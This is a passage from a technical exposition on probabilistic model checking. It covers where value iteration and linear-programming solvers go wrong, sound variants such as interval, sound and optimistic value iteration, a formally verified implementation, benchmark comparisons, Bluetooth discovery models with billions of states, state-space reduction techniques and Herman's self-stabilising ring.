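To maximise the probability of reaching the goal, a policy should move in every state except −(n − 1), where it should jump because a move can only fail or return to the start. Let q be the probability that a run from the start gets to state n − 1 before it returns. By symmetry, it gets to −(n − 1) with the same probability. From n − 1, the move reaches the goal half the time and otherwise restarts the run. From −(n − 1), the jump reaches the goal half the time and otherwise fails. One attempt therefore succeeds with probability q/2 + q/2 = q and fails with probability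 q/2. Success is twice as likely as failure, so the maximum probability is 2/3. The minimum is 1/3 by the mirrored argument.

In basic value iteration, jumping gives the start state an estimate of ½ after two rounds. The advantage of moving appears only in round 3, at the far end, where the estimate for state n − 1 rises to ¾. This increase spreads back towards the start, halving with every state. If n is 20, the start state gains 2⁻²¹ in round 22, a relative change of 0.00000095. With a relative threshold of 10⁻⁶, value iteration stops there and returns 0.5000005.

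In experiments with n = 20, Storm and mcsta both returned 0.500 for the maximum and 0.247 for the minimum. The correct values are 2/3 and 1/3.

In theory, linear programming and policy iteration are exact. Hartmanns and colleagues ran them with default settings on the same family and recorded the largest n for which the results were within 0.01 of the true values.

| Method or solver | Largest n solved correctly |
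|---|---|
| Linear programming with COPT, CPLEX or Gurobi | 18 |
| Policy iteration | 20 |
| Linear programming with HiGHS or Mosek | 22 |
| Linear programming with GLPK | 24 |
| Linear programming with Glop | 25 |
| Linear programming with lp_solve | 28 |
| Linear programming with SoPlex | 34 |

On larger models, nearly all the solvers return about ½ for both the maximum and the minimum. Glop and GLPK at first get only the maximum wrong, but Glop also gets the minimum wrong from n = 29 and GLPK from n = 52. Storm's exact arithmetic gives correct results but takes longer.

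### Why the exact methods fail

A linear-programming solver that works with rounded numbers accepts a solution if it violates no constraint by more than a set tolerance. Hartmanns and colleagues varied this tolerance for Gurobi and HiGHS, the fastest commercial and the fastest open-source solver in their tests. The two solvers failed at the same model sizes when their tolerances were equal.

Suppose the start state and the states on the negative side have the value ½, state n − 1 has the value ¾, and the excess over ½ halves with each state from n − 1 towards the start. These values satisfy every constraint of the linear program for the maximum except the one for the start state, which requires a value of at least ½ + 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. The program minimises the sum of all values, and these have a smaller sum than the correct ones. A solver that tolerates a violation of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ can therefore return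 ½ as the optimum.

| Tolerance | Largest n solved correctly | Violation at that n | Violation at the next n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 12 | 1.2 · 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 · 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 1.5 · 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 · 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 18 | 1.9 · 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 · 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 22 | 1.2 · 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 · 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 25 | 1.5 · 10⁻⁸ | 7.5 · 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 28 | 1.9 · 10⁻⁹ | 9.3 · 10⁻¹⁰ |

In every row, the results become wrong as soon as the violation falls below the tolerance. The default tolerance is 10⁻⁶ for Gurobi and 10⁻⁷ for HiGHS, which explains the difference between them in the previous table. With a stricter tolerance, the same problem occurs on a slightly larger model, and Gurobi's tolerance cannot be set below 10⁻⁹.

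For large models, policy iteration often evaluates each policy with an approximate solver. Hartmanns and colleagues prove that the error in the final result can be larger than the error of that solver.

The example has a single decision. Action a leads to a state where the run succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise fails. Action b leads to a state where the run succeeds with probability δ/2, fails with probability δ/2, and otherwise returns to the decision. A policy that always picks b eventually succeeds with probability 0.5. Suppose policy iteration starts with a. Under this policy, the state b leads to has value δ/2 + (1 − δ) · 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.4δ, so b is slightly better and the algorithm should switch. However, an inner solver with a permitted error of ε may return 0.1 + ε for a. If 0.4δ is less than ε, a appears better and the algorithm stops. With δ = 0.000002, an inner error of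 one millionth is enough to produce a final error of almost 0.4.

An exact inner solver avoids this. An inner solver that computes a lower and an upper bound for each action also avoids it, provided that policy iteration chooses an action only when that action's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others.

### Interval iteration: bounds from both sides

Haddad and Monmege also proposed a remedy for value iteration. Interval iteration runs a second set of estimates that starts from 1 instead of 0. The Bellman update never turns a set of estimates that are all too high into one that is too low anywhere, or the reverse. The true values therefore always lie between the two sets. On the two-action example, whose maximum probability is 6/7 or 0.8571, the bounds are:

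| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.852 | 0.861 |
| 4 | 0.8556 | 0.8583 |

If the algorithm stops when the bounds are less than 2ε apart and returns the midpoint, the error is below ε. A method with such a guarantee is called sound.

The two bounds must eventually meet, but end components can prevent this. If the example includes the "wait" action, the upper bound becomes max(1, 0.9, 0.8) = 1 in the first round and stays there. The same happens in larger end components, where each state's estimate stays at 1 because the next state's estimate is also 1.

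For maximum probabilities, the algorithm therefore first collapses end components. It replaces each maximal end component with a single state and keeps only the actions that can lead out of the component. If no action can, the new state counts as failure unless the component contains the goal. The maximum probability stays the same because some policy can travel from any state of the component to any other with probability 1, so it can use the best exit. In the example, collapsing removes "wait" and leaves a and b.

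Computing minimum probabilities does not require collapsing end components, because the graph searches already assign the value 0 to every state in an end component except the goal.

After this preparation, every policy reaches the goal or failure with probability 1. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) proves a minimum rate at which the bounds converge. If η is the smallest nonzero transition probability and every policy can reach the goal or failure from every state within I steps, then it does so with probability at least η^I. Each block of I rounds therefore multiplies the largest gap between the bounds by at most 1 − η^I.

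For the Haddad–Monmege chain with n = 20, η^I is 2⁻²⁰, and this formula guarantees a gap below 10⁻⁶ only after about 290 million rounds. The actual number is smaller, but it also roughly doubles with each step added to the chain. Interval iteration therefore avoids the wrong answer but takes much longer. On the five-state MDP for which PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248, it took roughly 300,000 rounds.

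Expected rewards cause an additional difficulty because, unlike probabilities, which are at most 1, they have no obvious upper bound. Algorithms can derive a bound from the model's graph, but Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) report in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that it tends to be far too high, so the upper estimates need many iterations to come down.

### Sound value iteration: using the undecided runs

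Quatmann and Katoen's algorithm is faster on many models because it also tracks how likely a run is to be undecided. For each state s in a Markov chain, it computes the probability xₖ(s) of reaching the goal within k steps and the probability yₖ(s) that the run is still undecided after k steps, meaning it has reached neither the goal nor a state from which the goal is unreachable.

Let v be the highest reachability probability of any undecided state. A run from that state either reaches the goal within k steps or is still in some undecided state, from which it succeeds with probability at most v. Therefore v ≤ x + yv, which gives v ≤ x/(1 − y). The state with the highest value is unknown, so the algorithm takes the largest such ratio over all undecided states as an upper bound u. The smallest ratio is a lower bound ℓ by the same reasoning. The probability for the initial state then lies between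 x + yℓ and x + yu. The method needs no starting values, so it also works for expected rewards.

One of their examples is a chain with three undecided states. The first state moves to the second with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays where it is. The second moves to the third with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns to the first. The third reaches the goal with probability 0.3, fails with probability 0.1 and returns to the first with probability 0.6. After three rounds, the numbers are:

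| State | x: goal reached | y: still undecided | x/(1 − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00003 | 0.99996 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

All three ratios are equal, so both bounds are 0.75 and the result, 0.00003 + 0.99996 · 0.75 = 0.75, is exact. Standard value iteration estimates 0.00003 at this point.

This chain is a favourable case because every run that finishes does so from the third state. In the Haddad–Monmege chain, the state next to the goal has a ratio close to 1 and the state next to failure has a ratio close to 0, so the bounds remain far apart until most runs have finished. Sound value iteration is therefore slow on that chain too.

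In an MDP, the policy that looks best can change as the upper bound falls, and a bound calculated for one policy may be too low for another. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, the largest ratio after two rounds is 0.29, although the true maximum is 0.5. The algorithm therefore records the smallest upper bound for which its current choices would remain best and never lowers the bound below that value, which keeps the bound at 0.75 in the example. Across 130 test problems, sound value iteration was about 20 percent faster on average than interval iteration. It still requires end components to be collapsed.

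### Optimistic value iteration: guess, then check

Standard value iteration is accurate on most models, but it provides no evidence that a given result is accurate. Optimistic value iteration, by Hartmanns and Kaminski, starts from that result and tries to prove it accurate.

The proof uses the fact that if u assigns a number to every state and one Bellman update raises none of these numbers, then u is an upper bound on the true values. This holds because standard value iteration can start from 0, which is below u. An update preserves this order, so the new estimates are no higher than the updated u, which is no higher than u. The estimates therefore never exceed u, and neither do the true values that they approach.

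The algorithm first runs standard value iteration until its usual stopping rule applies. It then guesses an upper bound by adding the permitted error to every estimate, and updates both the estimates and the upper bound. If no upper value rises, this proves the guess correct. If every upper value rises, or if any falls below its corresponding estimate, the algorithm rejects the guess and resumes standard value iteration with a stricter threshold.

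In Hartmanns and Kaminski's example, the start state under its best action reaches the goal with probability 0.1, stays where it is with probability 0.8, and otherwise fails. The true probability of reaching the goal is ½, and each round replaces an estimate v with 0.1 + 0.8v. With a threshold of 0.05, standard value iteration stops at 0.42, an error of 0.08. The algorithm adds the threshold to this estimate to get 0.47 as a guess for the upper bound. The next update raises the guess to 0.476, so the algorithm rejects it. After several more rounds, the lower estimate is 0.4738 and the guess is 0.5238. The update lowers the guess to 0.5190, and no other upper value rises. The true value must therefore lie between 0.4790 and 0.5190, and the algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.4990.

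Optimistic value iteration may never terminate. A guess can be a correct upper bound even though the update raises it in some state, and then the check cannot confirm it. Hartmanns and Kaminski saw no such case on 94 benchmark problems. All results with known answers were correct, and in most cases the method took less than 50 percent longer than standard value iteration. They also presented as an advantage that the method can compute probabilities without collapsing end components. However, on a later set of models chosen for their end components, Hartmanns and colleagues found several on which the method finished only after collapsing.

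### Rounding errors and exact arithmetic

All these guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but processors normally use floating-point numbers with limited precision. Between ½ and 1, standard double-precision numbers are 2⁻⁵³ apart. In the MDP family with n = 60, the advantage of moving has shrunk to 2⁻⁶¹ at the start state, so the computer rounds the result back to ½, and further iterations change nothing. Interval iteration has the same problem with its upper bound, which stays at 1, so the two bounds are correct but never meet.

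Rounding can also make a bound false by pushing a lower bound up or an upper bound down. To prevent this, a program can use the processor's directed rounding modes to round every operation on lower bounds down and every operation on upper bounds up. The interval becomes slightly wider, but it always contains the true value.

Exact arithmetic stores each number as a fraction of two whole numbers of any length. One exact method, rational search, runs standard value iteration, looks for a simple fraction near each estimate, and tests whether these fractions solve the equations exactly. If not, it keeps iterating. Another exact method is policy iteration that solves each induced chain by exact elimination. Exact methods avoid rounding errors, but the fractions can become very long. Rational search solved only 25 of 80 benchmark problems within the time limit when Hartmanns and colleagues tested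 it.

### A machine-checked implementation

A sound algorithm can still have an error in its published description or in its code. Kohlen and colleagues give an example of each. The published pseudocode of sound value iteration omits a detail that causes trouble on one of the 78 models in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, so ordinary testing could easily miss it. The mcsta implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards diverges on some inputs.

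They therefore implemented interval iteration for probabilities and proved the implementation correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program whose small trusted core checks every step of a proof. They first proved that the algorithm is correct with real numbers. Then they replaced its parts step by step with efficient ones, such as arrays and floating-point numbers, and proved that each replacement preserved correctness. The result is code in LLVM's low-level language, which compilers translate into machine instructions.

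Directed rounding made the proof manageable, because the proof only had to show that each operation turns correct bounds into correct bounds, without estimating the size of the rounding error. This works only for nonnegative numbers. For example, −2 is a lower bound for 1, but its square, 4, is not a lower bound for the square of 1. Probabilities are never negative, so they meet this restriction.

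The final theorem states that whenever the program stops, the computed bounds enclose the true probabilities in every state. Kohlen and colleagues also proved that the bounds become close in real-number arithmetic, but they only tested this for the actual program. On all 49 benchmark problems, which had between one million and 100 million states, the bounds came within 10⁻⁶ of each other.

The verified program was about as fast as the two unverified versions in mcsta, one in C# with normal rounding and one in C with directed rounding. Verified programs are often orders of magnitude slower than ordinary ones. Every problem took less than ten minutes. The verified program and the C version both used on average 20 percent more memory than the C# version.

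The proof covers the iteration but not the whole model checker. Unverified code in mcsta still reads the model, converts its probabilities into floating-point bounds and collapses end components.

Another approach is to leave the solver unverified and check each answer using a certificate, extra output that lets a separate program confirm the result. Kohlen and colleagues outline a certificate for interval iteration that would consist of the final bounds for all states, the MDP, and evidence that no end components remain to be collapsed. The checker would perform one more round and confirm that no lower bound falls and no upper bound rises. This shows that a solution of the Bellman equations lies between the bounds, and without end components there is only one solution. The checker would be simpler to verify than a solver, and developers could improve the solver without redoing any proofs.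 But the checker would have to read the entire MDP, which limits its speed.

### Comparing the algorithms in practice

In March 2026, Hartmanns and colleagues published their revised guide, which compares the algorithms on realistic models. They used ten linear-programming solvers and both Storm and mcsta, so that a flaw in one of these two programs would be less likely to decide the outcome. Most tests used 80 problems: 50 from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, 18 robot-navigation grids and 12 models with non-trivial end components. The Benchmark Set has no such end components, so earlier comparisons based on it could not show how well the algorithms handle them. Each run had a 15-minute time limit.

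A result counted as wrong if it differed from a known reference value by more than 0.1 percent. Reference values existed for 71 of the 80 problems. The threshold for value iteration was 10⁻⁶, so the error in a wrong result was more than a thousand times what a user might have expected.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard value iteration, Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Standard value iteration, mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
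| Linear programming, Gurobi with Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear programming, COPT | 44 | 1 | 35 |
| Linear programming, HiGHS | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| Linear programming, Mosek | 32 | 0 | 48 |
| Exact linear programming, SoPlex | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Exact linear programming, Z3 | 1 | 0 | 79 |

In Storm, interval, sound and optimistic value iteration produced no wrong results, and the interval and optimistic versions each solved 77 problems. In mcsta, the same three methods gave 12, 13 and 2 wrong results. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute at least some of these to errors in mcsta's code for collapsing end components, a step that the verified implementation leaves to unverified code. A sound algorithm was less reliable than standard value iteration when its preparation step was faulty.

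The accuracy of policy iteration depended on its inner solver. Several approximate solvers led to between 3 and 10 wrong results. Direct elimination led to none in either exact or floating-point arithmetic, and optimistic value iteration also led to none.

No algorithm was best on every model. Standard value iteration was usually the fastest, and the guide recommends optimistic value iteration as a sensible default. Policy iteration also did well when it started from a policy found by a few rounds of value iteration. Exact methods did much better when they split the model into strongly connected components, which are groups of states that can all reach one another, and solved the components in order from the end of the model. With this change, exact policy iteration solved as many as 50 problems, up from 27.

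Value iteration did badly on a separate set of 200 models from runtime monitoring, giving wrong answers on many of them, while policy iteration and linear programming did much better. These models are used to calculate the risk of continuing to operate a system, given a record of 50 to 1,000 past observations. They contain many transitions back to the initial state, much like the Haddad–Monmege chain, so similar structures also occur in practice.

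The comparison also depends on the order in which states are processed and on the computer used. Processing the states in random order made value iteration two to eight times slower than with Storm's usual order, which begins with the states furthest from the start. On more than ten problems, it was not unusual for two algorithms to differ by 30 percent on one computer and hardly at all on another. To solve a single model, Hartmanns and colleagues suggest trying four configurations that together came close to the best possible time on most of the 80 problems.

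Linear programming was almost always slower than the other methods, even though it is the only one with a polynomial worst case. That bound limits the time on the hardest models of a given size, and most benchmark models are easier. On these easier models, the estimates settle after relatively few rounds, and each round reads every transition only once. A linear-programming solver does far more work per step. Interior-point methods, which provide the polynomial guarantee, solve a large system of equations at each step. The simplex method has no such guarantee, yet Gurobi solved more of the 80 problems with its dual simplex method (47) than with its interior-point method (42).

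## Bluetooth device discovery: models with billions of states

Before two Bluetooth devices can exchange data, one has to find the other. Bluetooth shares its radio band with many other devices, so it avoids interference by hopping rapidly between 79 frequencies. Two devices that have not yet been in contact do not know each other's hopping sequence. The search succeeds when one transmits on a frequency while the other is listening on it. In *A Formal Analysis of Bluetooth Device Discovery*, Duflot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2006) used PRISM to compute how long this takes in the worst case. Their largest models had about 56 billion states, more than 500 times as many as the largest in the previous section.

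### How the devices find each other

Discovery uses 32 of the 79 frequencies, and time advances in slots of 312.5 microseconds. The searching device, or sender, transmits on two frequencies in two slots and then listens for a reply on the same two frequencies in the next two slots. It works through a list of 16 frequencies in this way, which takes 32 slots, or 10 milliseconds. After 128 repetitions, or 1.28 seconds, it changes to another list of 16. There are 32 lists, so the schedule repeats after about 41 seconds.

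The receiver changes frequency much more slowly, so that the two devices are eventually on the same frequency at the same time. It listens on one frequency for 36 slots, long enough for the sender to go through a whole list. If it hears nothing, it sleeps for 2,012 slots and then listens again. Every 1.28 seconds it moves to the next of the 32 frequencies. When it hears the sender, it waits two slots and replies on the same frequency. To avoid repeated collisions with other receivers, it then waits for a random even number of slots, from 0 to 254, before it listens again.

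The random wait is the only random part of the model, and there are no choices for a policy to make, so the model is a Markov chain. It contains one sender and one receiver, so replies cannot collide, but the receiver still performs the random wait. The model also leaves out radio noise and assumes that the two clocks run at the same speed.

### Why the models are so large

The number of states of a system grows as the product of the numbers of states of its parts, which is known as state-space explosion. A network-on-chip, which connects the parts of a processor through small routers, is a typical example. If each router has four buffers that hold between 0 and 4 packets each, one router has 5⁴ = 625 states. A two-by-two grid of routers has up to 625⁴ states, or about 153 billion, and a three-by-three grid has up to 625⁹, or about 1.5 · 10²⁵. The description in the PRISM language, though,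 grows by only one module per router.

In the Bluetooth model, the sender can be at any of 131,072 positions in its schedule. The receiver's frequency and the time until that frequency next changes also have 131,072 possible combinations. The receiver may start listening at any moment, so each sender position can occur with each receiver combination, giving 131,072² = 17,179,869,184 initial states. Many more states follow as the receiver listens, replies and waits.

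Duflot and colleagues had to consider all these initial states, because choosing any single one would have been arbitrary. PRISM computes a value for every state, so in principle one calculation is enough, but a model with all the initial states was too large for their workstation, which had 1 GB of memory. They therefore built 32 models, one for each frequency on which the receiver can start, with 536,870,912 initial states each. Every initial state belongs to exactly one of these models, so the largest of the 32 maximum times is the maximum for the whole system.

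### Removing steps that do not affect the answer

A simple way to shrink a model with long delays is to divide all durations by the same number. This does not work for Bluetooth, because some events take thousands of slots and others take only one. Duflot and colleagues made three changes that leave the results exactly the same:

- While the receiver sleeps, everything that happens is predictable. One transition with a cost of 2,012 slots can therefore replace 2,012 separate transitions. The largest value of the receiver's timer also falls from 2,012 to 254, the longest random wait.
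- At the start of a scan, the positions of the two devices already determine whether the receiver will hear anything. If it will not, the model skips the scan and combines it with the following sleep. Together they take 36 + 2,012 = 2,048 slots, which is exactly 64 passes through a list of frequencies, so the sender's new position is easy to compute.
- The receiver always replies on the frequency on which the sender is listening at that moment. The model therefore does not need to check whether the reply arrives.

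In one experiment, these changes reduced the model from 941 billion states to 3.4 billion. The time to build it fell from an hour to a minute, and the time to check it fell from more than 15 hours to two seconds.

Some tools can find such predictable steps automatically. The essential-states reduction removes a state if every run from it passes through one particular later state after a limited number of steps. For example, each state in a long sleep leads to the state where the receiver wakes up, so only the wake-up state needs to remain. For expected times, the reduction also has to carry over the time taken by the removed steps. When Hartmanns and colleagues tested it in mcsta, it made value iteration much faster on many of their 80 benchmark problems, although mcsta solved one fewer problem within the time limit. Their tests used models that already fitted in memory, whereas Duflot and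 colleagues removed the steps before building the model.

### Storing regular models as decision diagrams

Even the reduced model would be too large to store as a list. With 3.4 billion states and eight bytes per result, the results alone would need 27 GB. PRISM ran in 1 GB because it can store both the model and the results as multi-terminal binary decision diagrams. These diagrams represent each state as a series of bits. Each node tests one bit and has one branch for 0 and another for 1. Following the branches from the top leads to a number, such as a transition probability. Identical parts of the diagram are stored only once.

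Suppose a component with 131,072 states, or 17 bits, stays the same during a step. A table for this rule would need 131,072 entries, one for each state. A diagram can compare each bit before the step with the same bit after it, one bit at a time. If any pair differs, the probability is 0. If a pair matches, the remaining comparisons are the same whether both bits are 0 or both are 1, so both cases can lead to the same node. Each bit needs three nodes, which makes 51, plus the two end nodes for 0 and 1.

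The order of the tests affects the diagram's size. If the diagram tests all 17 old bits before any new ones, it has to encode the entire old state, which takes at least 131,072 nodes.

Decision diagrams therefore suit regular models, in which the same rule applies in many states. In their survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give this regularity as a reason the method worked well for randomised algorithms and communication protocols. The Orchard game is regular too, because the die behaves the same way however much fruit is left. According to Volk and colleagues, Storm stores the game's 22,469 states in a diagram with 88 nodes and its 44,954 transitions in one with 946.

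A model checker can calculate directly with the diagrams. To add two diagrams, for example, it follows both from the top and saves the result for each pair of nodes, so it never processes a pair twice. The work depends on the number of nodes instead of the number of states.

The results must also contain few different numbers, because the diagram needs a separate end node for each one. Nothing random happens before the first Bluetooth reply, so the time until then is always a whole number of slots, and the 3.4 billion states share only a few thousand values. The expected time until a second reply is an average over the possible random waits and can take many more values, which is probably one reason it took much longer to compute.

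### The worst-case discovery times

For a single reply, each of the 32 models had about 3.4 billion states. PRISM built each one in less than a minute and checked it in one or two seconds. The shortest time to receive the reply was two slots. The longest was 8,229 slots, or 2.57 seconds, and it occurred from 860,160 of the 17 billion initial states.

PRISM also returned the states that lead to the maximum, and Duflot and colleagues traced one such run:

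| Scan | Time from start | Receiver listens on | Sender transmits on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 1 | 1 and 18–32, then 3–18 | Missed: sender has just passed 1 |
| 2 | 0.64 s | 2 | 3–18 | Missed |
| 3 | 1.28 s | 2 | 3–18, then 4–19 | Missed |
| 4 | 1.92 s | 3 | 4–19 | Missed |
| 5 | 2.56 s | 3 | 4–19, then 1–4 and 21–32 | Heard |

In the first scan, the receiver just misses frequency 1. The lists that the sender uses during the next two scans don't include frequency 2, and by the time the receiver listens on frequency 3, the sender has dropped it. Four failed scans and the sleeps after them take 4 · 2,048 = 8,192 slots, which leaves 37 slots for the final scan and the reply.

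If all initial states are equally likely, the probability that the receiver replies without sleeping is 0.5003. This is close to one half because each list contains half of the 32 frequencies. In the earlier Bluetooth 1.1, the receiver replied only to every second message it heard, and the same probability was 0.2503.

For two replies, the models had about 56 billion states each, and PRISM took roughly 80 minutes to build them and 165 minutes to check them. The longest expected time was 16,565 slots, or 5.18 seconds, and in the worst runs the receiver slept eight times. Only 518 initial states, about one in 33 million, have this expected time, so a simulation with randomly chosen initial states could easily miss them all.

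The exact probability of two replies without any sleep is 0.4612. Duflot and colleagues calculated that it would be 0.4554 if the times to the first and second replies were independent and had the same distribution, an assumption that avoids the larger model. The values differ because a receiver that has slept before its first reply is less likely to sleep before its second. The error is small here, but establishing that required the exact calculation. For more replies, Duflot and colleagues had to divide the initial states more finely, and they obtained only partial results for up to five.

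### Merging states that behave alike

Bisimulation is a general way to shrink a model without changing its results. It groups the states into classes, and each class becomes a single state of the smaller model. In a Markov chain, two states may share a class only if they have the same relevant labels and rewards, and the same total probability of moving into each class. In an MDP, the labels and rewards must still match, and each action of one state must have a matching action in the other with the same probabilities of moving into each class.

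An algorithm called partition refinement finds the largest possible classes. It first groups the states by label and reward, and then splits any class whose states have different probabilities of moving into some class. It repeats this until there is nothing left to split. Take a chain with four states, in which the goal is final:

| From | To start | To left | To right | To goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
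| Start | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The algorithm starts with two classes, the goal and the other three states. Left and right move to the goal with probability 0.2, but the start never moves there directly, so the algorithm puts the start in its own class. Left and right both move to the start with probability 0.5, to the goal with probability 0.2, and to the class {left, right} with probability 0.3, so the algorithm keeps them together and stops. In the merged chain, the expected number of steps m from {left, right} to the goal satisfies m = 1 + 0.3m + 0.5(1 + m), so m = 7.5, and the expected number from the start is 8.5. Both values are the same in the original chain.

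Bisimulation removes 95 percent of the states in the Orchard game. Much of this reduction is possible because the four types of fruit play the same role. Having three apples and one pear left is equivalent to having one apple and three pears, so the 625 possible combinations of fruit on the trees fall into 70 classes.

Yet a large reduction does not always save time. In the tests by Hartmanns and colleagues, computing the classes took more time than it saved on almost all of the 80 problems, both with standard value iteration and with an exact form of policy iteration. This is probably because partition refinement, like value iteration, has to read the transitions repeatedly. For a single query, a tool may therefore finish solving the original model before it could have reduced it. The reduction is more useful when the same model will be queried many times, or when the later analysis needs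 much more computation. The tests covered only Storm's implementation, which uses decision diagrams, so another implementation might do better.

Bisimulation also usually needs the full model as input. Duflot and colleagues could not use it for Bluetooth, because the unreduced models were too large for the available algorithms.

### Symmetry and the order of events

A model checker can use the symmetry between identical components while it builds the model. Ten interchangeable devices with four states each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If it only matters how many devices are in each state, 286 combinations remain, and the model checker can generate just one representative for each set of counts. Duflot and colleagues expected to need methods of this kind for a model with several receivers. The reduction is smaller when position matters. For example, a ring of 21 identical processes is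 symmetric only under rotation, which reduces the number of states by a factor of at most 21.

Partial-order reduction applies when components act independently and the order of their actions makes no difference. If ten components each take one step, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, one for each set of components that could have already moved. Following a single fixed order visits only 11 of them. Probabilistic models need stricter conditions than ordinary ones for the reduction to be safe. According to Hartmanns and colleagues, prototypes achieved significant reductions on some models, but no widely used probabilistic model checker offers the method.

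### Using a coarser model to bound the answer

An abstraction can also merge states that behave differently, if bounds on the answer are enough. Suppose a run moves from its start state to u or v, each with probability ½. In u, action a reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and action b with probability 0.3. In v, the only action reaches it with probability 0.8. All other outcomes are failures. The maximum probability of reaching the goal is ½ · 0.6 + ½ · 0.8 = 0.7.

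Game-based abstraction merges u and v into one block and treats the result as a game. One player decides whether the run is in u or v. The other then chooses an action to try to reach the goal. If the first player tries to prevent success, it picks u, the second player picks a, and the value is 0.6. If the first player helps, it picks v, and the value is 0.8. The true maximum lies between these two values.

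The coarse model is sufficient to check whether some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.5. For a more precise answer, the algorithm splits a block in which the two versions of the game lead to different choices, and solves the game again. In the example, separating u from v gives exactly 0.7.

The game keeps the uncertainty caused by merging separate from the choices in the original MDP. A simpler abstraction would turn the block into one state with all three actions and take the minimum and maximum over those actions. The lower bound would then be only 0.3, because the minimum would include action b, which a good policy would never choose.

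### Exploring only the states that matter

Partial exploration, the method PET uses, leaves some states out of the model. Suppose a machine needs 100 steps for a task and, at each step, has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a fault-handling mode with ten million states. What happens in that mode can change the probability of finishing the task by at most 100 · 0.000001 = 0.0001. If an error of that size is acceptable, PET can leave out the ten million states.

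An algorithm can find such parts. It gives every unexplored state a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, simulates runs, and adds the states they visit to the explored part. Then it updates the bounds of the explored states as in interval iteration. It repeats the simulation and updates until the bounds for the initial state are close enough. The explored part is called a core if, under every policy, the probability of ever leaving it is below a chosen limit.

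According to Hartmanns and colleagues, partial exploration can make the analysis faster or slower, depending on the model's structure. It saves little if runs spread evenly over the states. It also needs great precision for rare failures, because a bound of 0.0001 is useless for an event with probability 0.00000001. For the worst case in Bluetooth discovery, all 17 billion initial states mattered, however unlikely each was.

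### Solving the parts separately

Compositional methods analyse the parts of a system and combine the results without building the full model. This is easiest when the parts run in sequence. Suppose a production line has 100 identical stations, each with 10,000 states, and an item passes each station with probability 0.99. The full model has a million states, but we only need to solve one station to find that the item passes the whole line with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

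When the model includes choices, one number per part may not be enough. Suppose one policy leaves a part by the left exit with probability 0.6 and by the right exit with probability 0.3, while another does so with probabilities 0.2 and 0.75. Which is better depends on what happens after each exit. If the left exit leads to success with probability 0.9 and the right exit with probability 0.5, the first policy succeeds with probability 0.69 and the second with 0.555. If both exits are equally likely to lead to success, the second policy is better. The analysis of the part therefore has to keep both sets of exit probabilities, and the number of such sets can become large.

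Parts that run at the same time are harder to check separately, but doing so can save more, because their sizes would otherwise multiply. In assume-guarantee reasoning, one might first prove that a channel loses each message with probability at most 0.01, whatever the sender does and whatever happened before. One can then check the sender without the details of the channel. If the sender makes three attempts, the probability that all of them fail is at most 0.01³, or one in a million. For a network-on-chip, each check could cover one router together with assumptions about the traffic from its neighbours. The difficulty is finding assumptions that are both true and strong enough to prove the requirement.

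### Herman's ring: from checked cases to a proof

All these methods work on a model of a fixed size. Protocol designers often want a result that holds for every size, but a model checker can only provide evidence for one. An example is Ted Herman's self-stabilising ring, whose processes normally pass around exactly one token. A fault can leave several tokens in the ring, and the algorithm then has to return it to a stable state with a single token.

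The ring has an odd number N of processes, and each process stores one bit. A process has a token if its bit equals that of its left neighbour. In every step, all processes act at once. A process without a token copies its neighbour's bit, and a process with a token sets its own bit at random. Each token therefore stays where it is or moves on by one place, with probability ½ each. If two tokens meet, both disappear, so the number of tokens remains odd.

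Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2012), in *Probabilistic Verification of Herman's Self-Stabilisation Algorithm*, checked the ring with PRISM. For N = 31, the model has more than two billion states, but PRISM took less than a second to build it and show from its graph alone that the ring stabilises with probability 1. Finding the expected time requires numerical calculation, which they did for rings of up to 21 processes. The largest of these models has 2,097,152 states and more than ten billion transitions.

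The smallest ring has three processes and eight states, so it can be solved by hand. In states 000 and 111, all three bits are equal and every process has a token. In the other six, exactly one process has a token, so the ring is stable. From 000 or 111, all three processes choose random bits, and the bits are all equal again with probability 2/8 = ¼. The expected time t therefore satisfies t = 1 + ¼t, which gives t = 4/3.

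Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan found that the expected time for any ring with three tokens is 4abc/N, where a, b and c are the distances between neighbouring tokens. For the three-process ring, this gives 4 · 1 · 1 · 1/3 = 4/3, as before.

The formula holds because of how the product abc changes in one step. Each distance grows by one, shrinks by one or stays the same, and its average change is 0. But a token that moves shortens the distance ahead of it and lengthens the one behind. Multiplying out the new distances shows that this lowers the product by (a + b + c)/4 on average, which is N/4, so 4abc/N falls by an average of exactly 1 per step. When two tokens meet, one of the distances is 0, so 4abc/N is 0 and the ring is stable. The expected number of steps must then equal the starting value of 4abc/N.

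The product abc is largest when the three tokens are evenly spaced. Each distance is then N/3, and the expected time is 4N²/27, or about 0.148N². In 2005, McIver and Morgan conjectured that no starting configuration, with any number of tokens, has a longer expected time. This is surprising, because a ring with more tokens needs more collisions before only one is left.

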